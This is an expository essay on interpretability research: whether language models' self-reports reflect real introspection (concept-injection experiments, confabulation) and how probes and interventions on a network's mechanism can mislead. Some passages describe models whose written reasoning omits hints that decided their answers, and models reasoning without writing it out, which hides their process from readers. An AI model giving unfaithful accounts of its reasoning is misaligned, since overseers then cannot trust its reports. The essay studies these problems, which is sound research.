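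Two of the best-known teams have turned away from complete explanations for now. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, made partly because of urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it does. This strengthens the case for looking inside such models, although the most thorough way of doing so doesn't yet work on them.

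Tools for reading a model's activations have advanced fastest. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a formula that translates the activations in the middle of a model into the concepts they represent. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary. Finding the right intermediate step in the activations is good evidence that the model did not go straight from question to answer, but researchers still have to change that step and see whether the answer changes to show that the answer depended on it.

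*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic than most of the field has been. It argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, without training a second network to untangle them. The main example is an old image-recognition network whose last layer had looked too muddled to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the broader claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study large models directly, but they would still have to find out how millions of well-understood neurons work together on a hard problem.

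Copying and removal also require access to a model's weights, which companies keep secret for their best models. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this research generally covers small models and narrow tasks, except for developers' own studies, which outsiders can't easily repeat. They also found almost no evidence beyond behaviour for agents at work, which use tools and stored notes and deal with other agents.

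## Whether a model's reports about itself are real self-knowledge

A language model asked what it is thinking, or why it gave an answer, usually replies fluently. The reply may be a *confabulation*, the psychologists' term for a plausible account of one's own states or reasons that isn't based on them.

Introspection is the fullest test of the argument for inspection, because all four premises may well be true of it. A report counts as self-knowledge only if the right kind of process produced it. Because of the gaming problem, fluent reports are about equally likely whether or not a model has any access to its own activations, and more conversation tends to produce more reports of the same kind. Since 2025, researchers have also been able to apply the fourth premise by changing a model's activations and asking whether it detects a change.

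### Four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria that a model's report about itself must meet to demonstrate introspection. Each rules out a different way a model could give a convincing answer without introspecting.

- *Accuracy*: the report must be true. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed here when it described adding 36 and 59 by carrying.
- *Grounding*: the report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, is correct. But it may have learned that sentence in training without consulting anything about its own structure.
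- *Internality*: the state must not influence the report by way of text the model has already written. If researchers push a model to keep mentioning volcanoes, it may work out after a few sentences that it has an obsession with volcanoes. Anyone reading those sentences could do the same.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model must register the fact about its own state internally, and not just put the state into words. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that make a model likely to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as is natural, and the stimulation supplies the next word. The report is true and has an internal cause, but nothing in the model recognised the state before the word appeared.

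The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey does not claim to have demonstrated it directly. The experiments offer indirect evidence by using questions that a model can't answer just by outputting a word it already represents internally.

### Could an outsider have given the same report?

You can feel your own hunger, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a medical test. Philosophers call this advantage *privileged access*. Researchers test for it in a language model by comparing the model's reports with the guesses of an outsider who has the same text.

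Some impressive self-reports are no more accurate than another model's estimates. Models can sometimes estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into their choice of words. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that when Song and colleagues asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the true setting. A different model could estimate the temperature just as well from the prompt and the sentence.

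Results from other tests are mixed, according to van Duijn and colleagues. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests it used information missing from the records. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

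The answer to a question about a model's activations may be predictable from the prompt alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models evidence that conflicted with what they had learned, for example that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. For the strength of the true answer, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier using only the network's initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 57% of the time.

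The classifier's result shows that a model could reach Gemma's score without consulting its own activations, so the score is poor evidence of introspection. It doesn't show that Gemma was using the same clues, because the classifier had many more examples to learn from.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey's main method, *concept injection*, avoids this problem by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. In outline, it works like this:

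1. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and records its activations just before it answers. The average of the activations for many other words is then subtracted, which leaves a list of numbers, or *vector*, that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, the experimenter explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and that some trials will be controls with no injection.
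3. The experimenter multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer, which is one of the successive stages of the network's computation. The addition begins just before the question and continues while the model answers.
4. The model has to say whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

In one example, the vector came from comparing text in capital letters with ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern, which it associated with loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its answer, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept, so the report meets the internality criterion.

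Lindsey repeated the test with 50 randomly chosen words. At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. The models Anthropic had released to the public never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

The model correctly reports only 20% of injections, but a report of an injection is still informative because there were no false alarms in 100 trials. If the true rate of false alarms were above 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be less than 5%. Taking 3% as an upper limit, such a report is more than six times as likely with an injection as without one. A denial is nearly useless, because the model also denies most real injections.

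Lindsey tested whether the injected vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes by injecting them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. Yes answers did not increase. Lindsey also tested whether a vector made the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought was just a way to do so. In this version, the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials.

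The explanation in the prompt matters a great deal, though. When the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Lindsey warns that models often add details about the experience that nobody can verify, and that people do not normally inject vectors into models.

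### Words placed in the model's mouth

In a second experiment, the model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but the experimenter filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

The experimenter then reran the conversation with the bread vector added to the activations before the word "bread" appeared. The model was more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason for thinking of the word. Injecting the vector after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on rereading the conversation to judge whether "bread" was a sensible reply.

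The experiment shows that a report can meet one of the criteria and fail another. The model's claim was grounded, because it changed when the internal state changed, but the experimenter had chosen the word and the model's explanation was false. People who rely on such reports need to know that one can depend on a real internal state and still include an invented explanation of it.

In Claude Opus 4.1, this effect was strongest when the injection came slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts did not produce it. Lindsey concludes that models have several separate mechanisms for different kinds of report, so success at one kind is a poor predictor of success at another.

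### Detecting something without knowing what it is

Naming the injected concept may be the least introspective part of the first experiment, even though it seems the most impressive. Adding a bread vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" in any context. A model could therefore notice something odd, start guessing, and have the vector push it towards the right word.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this explanation with 821 concepts in two large models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Llama's figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model falsely claimed to detect an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50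 for Llama.

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words with no apparent connection to the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. A model with partial access to the concept might instead guess a related word, such as "water" when "ocean" was injected.

Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the injection at the end of the question, so it could no longer push the model's answer directly. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. The timing of guesses also suggests that the injection had been pushing the answer directly. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words on average for one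 of the layers tested. One would expect this delay if the vector needed time to pull the model away from "apple".

These results undermine the claim that a model knows what an injected thought was about when it names it correctly, at least in these two models. They don't undermine the claim that the models can detect an injection, but Lederman and Mahowald's controls weaken that claim too. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had itself. Even at a layer and strength where the difference was large, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It also said yes in 16.3% of its coherent answers when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than it said yes to any of these questions, so a general tendency to agree explains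 some of its detections but not all.

### An intervention or just something odd?

A model might detect that its internal state is unusual without detecting that someone has intervened to change it. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an unusual internal state also had an intervention, so we can't tell from the model's success which of the two it was detecting.

Singh and colleagues separated them by adding trials that changed only the prompt, not the activations. In this "gaslight" condition, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's original pattern, often reported an injected thought. When Singh and colleagues offered "a manipulation of the text" as a third possible answer, both models still failed to tell the two kinds of trial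 apart. Llama tended to report an injection, while Qwen tended to report nothing.

This result means that success in the original test does not prove a model can tell when someone has altered its activations. The result is weaker evidence against introspection in a broader sense. A prompt about an obsession with volcanoes presumably does change a model's internal state, just as telling someone to think about elephants makes her think about them. If she then reports an intrusive thought about elephants, she is right about the thought even if she is wrong about where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source. They could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot access those models' activations.

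If the models have a general alarm for anything unusual, a meaningless disturbance should also set it off. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three smaller open models. Each model was given ten numbered words, with an injection at one word or at none, and had to give the number of the affected word or answer "none". With concept vectors, the three models identified the right word 48%, 72% and 84% of the time. With random vectors of the same size, the rates were 0.8%, 6.7% and 0%, and the models reported an injection about as rarely as when there was none. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general alarm.

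That test used concepts the models had already located well in earlier trials, which helps explain the size of the gap. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence to the contrary. Its model, OLMo 3 32B, read nine sentences and had to say which one had been altered. It was right in 89.6% of trials at the best setting, and half the trials used random vectors rather than concept vectors. Even if it located every concept vector correctly, it must also have located at least 79% of the random ones.

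The difference may come from the form of the question. OLMo had to choose a sentence, while Zou's models could answer "none". A model might have information about a random disturbance and use it when forced to guess, but still answer "none" when that option is available. The studies also used different models and different ways of adding the vectors, so finding out would take a direct comparison.

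### From the disturbance to the answer

The next step was to find the parts of a model that turn an injection into a report. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, did this for Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey was one of the authors. They used features like those that revealed how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two main groups:

- "Gate" features favour the answer no. They are active by default, so the model normally denies detecting anything.
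- "Evidence carriers" come earlier in the network. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones. When an injection activates enough of them, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer yes.

Macar and colleagues tested this account by setting the main gate features to the values they would have had without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, although the injected vector was still there. When they instead gave the gates their injected values without injecting anything, the model claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Altering the gates made much less difference to whether the model could name the concept when they forced its answer to begin with "Yes". Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore depend largely on different parts of the network, as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from behaviour.

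The gates seem to develop in the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, so its claims were not evidence of an injection. A similar model, OLMo 3.1 32B, was no better after training on example answers. It began to distinguish real injections only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, whatever subject the pairs covered. This counts against the idea that the models learned when to claim an injected thought merely by imitating human writing, though imitation did give them the words to make the claim.

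Training can also hide the ability, because models learn to refuse some requests and often to deny having thoughts. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it registered nothing. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction responsible for refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found a related effect in trials where their models had answered "no". Middle-layer activations often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without an injection, but the later layers reversed this.

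Zou and colleagues found a similar division in their smaller models, where one group of components affected whether the model reported an injection and another affected which word it named. When they returned the first group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none", even though the second group still carried the location. They argue that the report is therefore more than a direct translation of the disturbance into words, as Lindsey's fourth criterion requires.

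This is some evidence for the fourth criterion, but a simple device could pass the same test. A burglar alarm may have one part that registers which window has opened and another that decides whether to ring. Disconnecting the second part silences the alarm while the first still registers the window, but nobody would say that the alarm has self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues make a similar point with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would be accurate and grounded, but it would not represent the system's own state as such.

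### How much could a model report?

Locating a disturbance may also be easier than it looks. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe to find the altered sentence from OLMo's activations just before the model answered. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights, compared with 11.1% for guessing. An injection leaves traces that spread through later parts of the calculation just because of how such networks are built.

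Early in training, the probe identified the location correctly 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. The model learned to give the location only later. Its success shows that it learned to use a trace that was already there, much as a person might learn to tell which of her fingers someone had pinched. That skill wouldn't let her report how her liver was working, and the model's success likewise doesn't show that it can report on its other internal processes.

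Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest why models might know some of their states and not others. They looked for activations that generally make a model more likely to use a particular word later, and found that only a small set of concepts is available in this form at any moment. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting deeply, these concepts included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. A model with this set suppressed could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex internal reasoning.

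On this account, whether models can introspect is too general a question. A model might report accurately on concepts in the small set and confabulate about everything else. If the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for addition lay outside its set, the model would have had no access to them and would have described the textbook method instead. Nobody has tested this explanation of the mistake.

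### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

A reasoning model can build on its written working, as a person does with notes on paper. The working can be useful in this way and still leave out something that decided the answer, even though readers naturally treat it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions of this kind by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a complete account of the model's reasoning would have mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

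Both models date from early 2025, and the figures may be different for later ones. The method also measures only one kind of failure, which is leaving out the hint. A model that does this may still have worked through the steps it wrote down, and used the hint to choose between two plausible answers.

Changing the prompt was enough to show that the written reasoning was incomplete, without access to activations, so the third premise of the argument for inspection is false for that claim. Showing that written reasoning is *faithful* is much harder. A model may mention a hint simply because hints are a natural thing to comment on, and the hints a researcher thinks of are a small sample of everything that could influence an answer, so experiments on the prompt can't establish that an account is complete.

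### Do the report and the behaviour have the same cause?

Injected concepts are artificial, and it would be more useful for a model to know the reasons for its own choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied this by giving models preferences that nobody had put into words. They invented preferences for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and very little about its price. The researchers set the strength of each preference at random, so common sense was no help in guessing it. They then trained Qwen3-32B to choose for the characters, showing it only pairs of products and the right choice.

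In separate conversations, the model had to say how much weight it gave to each attribute. Nobody had trained it to do this, and it could not see its earlier choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated well with the hidden preferences (0.82) but poorly with its reports (about 0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 with the hidden preferences and 0.83 with its reports. Someone who looked only at the choices would have seen little difference between the two versions.

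An accurate report could still be a confabulation that happens to be right, so Atkinson and colleagues checked whether the reports and choices depended on the same parts of the network. They made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one, by training small additional sets of weights on a single new character. They then estimated how much each part of those weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

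The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how well the model did the other. The accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices tend to share a cause, and the researchers didn't need to understand what the reports said to obtain it.

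The two groups' scores overlap, however, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report is genuine. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that gives the right answer by an unrelated route. The model may also have learned in training that Gregor Samsa hates noise, and used this fact both to choose for him and to answer the question. The report and the choice would then share a cause, but the model would be reporting a fact about Samsa and would not need to have observed its own decision.

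### The result that would settle it

Interventions have shown that some reports depend on internal states, and that neither recited phrases nor clues in the text can explain them. But models may only be detecting unusual activity and guessing the rest. Similarly, their accurate reports about preferences may come from stored facts.

To decide between these explanations, an experiment would have to study a state that arises in ordinary use, such as how heavily a model weighs noise when it chooses a washing machine. Researchers would need to find the activations that make noise count against a machine, and a separate internal record of how heavily the model is weighing noise. Changing the weighting should change both the model's choices and its report, while changing only the record should change the report but not the choices.

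A model that confabulates would fail the first part, because its report would stay the same while its choices changed. If the model were only putting its preference into words, there would be no separate record to find. If it were repeating a stored fact about Samsa, its report of a decision would not change when researchers altered how it weighed noise in that decision. An outsider could not match a model that passed, because the text would be identical throughout. Atkinson and colleagues have come closest to the first part and Zou and colleagues to the second, but neither team has shown both for the same ordinary state.

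## How inspection of the mechanism can mislead

An account of what happens inside a network, like a fluent answer, can be convincing but wrong. This is the main objection to the fourth premise of the argument for inspection, that looking inside would show whether a capability is real. An examiner who looks inside a network sees only numbers. To say that some of them hold the carry in a sum, she needs a method for interpreting them, and she may find a carry with that method whether or not the network uses one. Her finding then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like a pass on a test that any system would pass.

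### Information that the network never uses

In the imaginary adding network, a probe could read the carry from unit B, although no later step used it. Real networks also hold information they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks whose task depended on a grammatical property, such as whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, with networks whose task did not. All of them learned their word representations from scratch, so none had picked up the property in earlier training. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both groups.

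A probe may also succeed because of its own training rather than because of the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Suppose a probe identifies each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the *control task*, researchers assign every distinct word a random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right has presumably memorised them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

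Subtracting a probe's score on control labels from its score on the real ones can overturn a result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a large probe seemed able to read the colour of a named object from a Llama model's activations, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time. It scored 88.2% on the control labels, so the 82.4% was no evidence that the activations held the colour. A similar probe for the first letter of a word, on a Gemma model, did beat its control, scoring 91% against 35%.

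The check is imperfect because the control score depends partly on the activations, not just on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes read an untrained network instead of a trained one. Simple probes reduce the problem. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes that linear probes, which just add up weighted activations, tend to be more selective than flexible ones. A probe on unit B would pass all of these checks, but even a simple and highly selective probe cannot show that the network uses what the probe reads.

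### Interventions that create the effect they measure

Changing a network's activations to test whether it uses them can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a three-unit network that outputs the number it receives. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on it.

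An examiner copies part of the activations from a run with input 9 into a run with input 5. If that part encodes the number, the output should change from 5 to 9.

| What the examiner copies | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit 3 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of units 1 and 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

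The last row copies a combination of units, as researchers usually do in real networks. Copying the sum of units 1 and 2 means setting it to 9, its value in the run on 9, while leaving the difference between the two units at 5, so unit 1 becomes 7 and unit 2 becomes 2. Unit 2, which is normally 0, now adds 4 to the output, and the network prints 9. The examiner would conclude that this combination carries the input, but the network normally uses unit 3, which she never touched, and her intervention activated a second route that is normally inactive.

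Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier researchers had traced how it does this, and one layer seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov's team trained a *direction* in that layer, a weighted combination of its units, to have as large an effect as possible when copied. Copying it from a sentence with the names in the other order cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Copying the entire layer instead increased the preference by 8%.

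The team then removed the part of the direction that could not affect later layers. The effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%, whereas it would have changed little if the remaining part had been carrying the information.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such a result an illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could describe the three-unit network's activations using different axes, which would make the suspect combination look like the true carrier, but they note that in a real model the new description would have to mix activations from different components. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition would also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and they attribute the practical cases to the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions.

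Training can inflate an effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied why, in published results, copying a trained part of a network's state often changes the output more than copying the whole state. In one small model reading a film review, a single trained direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. They proved that the effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves an answer by 10 and one part moves it by 30, the remainder must move it back by about 20. Training that rewards a larger effect selects parts like this one. When they changed only the training goal, to matching the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that researchers have found the right part.

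### A carry that the model may not use

One such mistake involves the carry in two-digit addition. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. They looked for an internal record of the carry that they could copy from one sum to another. For example, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The usual search had failed to find such a record, but a slightly more flexible search found a direction that often changed the answer as intended.

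The direction the search found combined two unrelated lines in the activations. The first line separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't. Moving the activations along the second, at right angles to the first, raised or lowered the answer by ten. Because the search had combined the two, copying a difference along the first line also moved the activations along the second. When the researchers removed both lines from the activations, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before.

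They call such a combination a *parasite feature*. To show how easily one can arise, they searched another model for a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They found a direction that worked for this rule too.

Unit A in the imaginary network passed the same copying test as this false carry. But removing unit A broke the sums that needed a carry, while removing the false carry had little effect. Removal tests are not decisive either, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The experiment shows that this direction is poor evidence that Llama carries, but it doesn't rule out that Llama does.

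### Many explanations of one small network

Inspection can also find an explanation that fits perfectly when many others fit equally well. For example, *exclusive or* (XOR) gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A system could compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "1 then 0" and for "0 then 1", and answer 1 if it finds either. Both procedures give the same output on all four possible inputs, so inspecting the mechanism seems to be the way to find out which one the system uses.

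Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as steps in a logical calculation, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when values were copied between runs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

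These totals overstate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm as a separate explanation each time it appears in different units. A circuit that works alone also may not be the one the whole network uses. And a task with only four inputs is easy for an explanation to fit. Networks trained on several logical tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five. Preferring the simplest interpretation did not narrow these to one, and the researchers doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Nobody has shown whether the problem is as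 bad in large language models, where an exhaustive search is impossible.

Moore's theorem guarantees that any finite experiment on behaviour leaves a rival explanation, and these results show that common tests of mechanism can leave many. This is sometimes harmless. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. Engineers who only want to predict or control a network may not need to choose between explanations either. But someone who wants to know whether the network carries needs a test that separates explanations with a carry from those without.

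### How to match any network to any algorithm

Someone can make the table program appear to carry by translating its states into those of the carrying program. She says that the table program is in the state "last digit 5, carry 1" when it reaches the entry for 47 and 38. To delete the carry, she moves the program to an entry containing 75, such as the one for 40 and 35. It then prints 75, just as the carrying program does when someone deletes its carry. With a long enough list of such translations, she can match every change to the carrying program with a change to the table program. But she is the hidden helper, because she did the arithmetic when she wrote the list.

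Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a perfect match of this general kind exists between almost any neural network and any algorithm for the same task, if there is no limit on how complicated the translation, or *mapping*, may be. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
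- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Much of the result depends on the second and third conditions. Because the activations identify the input, a mapping can assign them whatever intermediate result the algorithm would have reached. The mapping can also translate a change to the algorithm into activations that produce the matching output, because every output is reachable.

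The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task, which was again to name the person who receives something. The algorithm first worked out the order in which the names appeared. Using a small neural network as the mapping, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A perfect match found this way is therefore no evidence that a trained model uses the algorithm.

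### The rock that computes everything

Philosophers made a similar argument decades earlier against the simple view that a physical object carries out a computation if some mapping takes the object's successive states to the steps of the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes how Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used "triviality arguments" against such views. For example, if we label the state of a rock warming in the sun "received 47 and 38" at noon, "carry 1" a second later, and "85" a second after that, then by the simple view the rock has added two numbers. With other labels, it could have computed anything else.

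David Chalmers replied that an object implements a computation only if its parts correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the corresponding ways. A sequence of states with convenient labels is not enough. The object must therefore also do the right thing for inputs it was not given. If the input had been 41 and 32, the rock should have gone through "no carry" to "73". The rock was not adding, because it would have warmed up in the same way whatever anyone called its state at noon.

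This reply works for the rock but not for the mappings in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because those mappings also give the right result for other inputs and when someone changes an intermediate step. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument. They accept that the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that every such statement is an explanation. They think a good explanation should help people predict what the system will do in circumstances they have not yet observed.

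They give the example of a child who is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the relation between the shapes, "same" or "different", matches the relation between the faces. If she does this by working out the relation in each pair and then comparing the two relations, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she fails, the explanation was wrong or too general, however well it fitted her earlier answers.

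### Believing or merely accepting

Even a correct account of a network's parts may not settle which mental state, if any, they amount to. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) makes this argument about belief. Researchers have trained probes on activations produced by statements such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", each labelled true or false. Some have found a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones, but this may leave open whether the model believes the statements on the "true" side.

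Friedman and Duede object that evidence that a model believes certain statements might look the same if the model merely *accepted* them. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "accept" to mean treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, with or without believing it. A barrister, for example, may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. Like beliefs, acceptances guide what people say and have to be reasonably consistent with one another, so a probe trained on true and false statements could pick up either. The two may differ when only the stakes change. Belief responds to evidence, so it should stay the same, whereas acceptance may depend on the stakes.

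The labels are also ambiguous, because most statements labelled true are widely believed by experts, and a probe might be tracking expert belief instead of truth. One early probe, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, a weakness that showed only when it was tested on new kinds of sentence. Later researchers found directions that also worked on negated statements.

Friedman and Duede compare this with a dispute in neuroscience. In 2017 John Krakauer and colleagues argued that studying neural circuits without studying behaviour would not explain how brains work, just as studying an ostrich feather would not lead anyone to discover flight. They also cited the weakly electric fish, which senses objects through distortions in an electric field. Researchers had been applying signals that covered the whole fish. When they watched fish catching prey, they learned that such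 signals came mostly from other fish communicating, while prey produced local ones. When they applied local signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

This is a good argument against relying on one probe and one set of sentences, but it doesn't make probes useless for telling belief from acceptance. An experimenter could ask a model whether a certain bridge can bear ten tonnes, first as a quiz question and then on behalf of a driver about to cross. The evidence about the bridge would be the same both times. If the model answered more cautiously the second time, its behaviour alone might not show whether it had stopped treating the claim as true or had only changed what it was willing to say. A well-tested probe could help to show which had happened. Friedman and Duede themselves think that research on mechanisms is worth pursuing, and they regard designing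 suitable data for such a probe as a research task in itself.

### What makes an account of a mechanism trustworthy

A claim about a mechanism needs evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were false. One way to check this is to repeat the whole procedure on a network that lacks the mechanism. The perfect matches with untrained language models show that the method succeeds even when there is nothing to find. But an untrained network lacks every learned ability, so a better result on a trained network may show only that it has learned something relevant. A more demanding control is to look for a false mechanism in a trained network, as Sutter and colleagues did with the rule about masculine and feminine subjects. If a method also finds the false rule, finding a plausible one is weak evidence that the network uses it.

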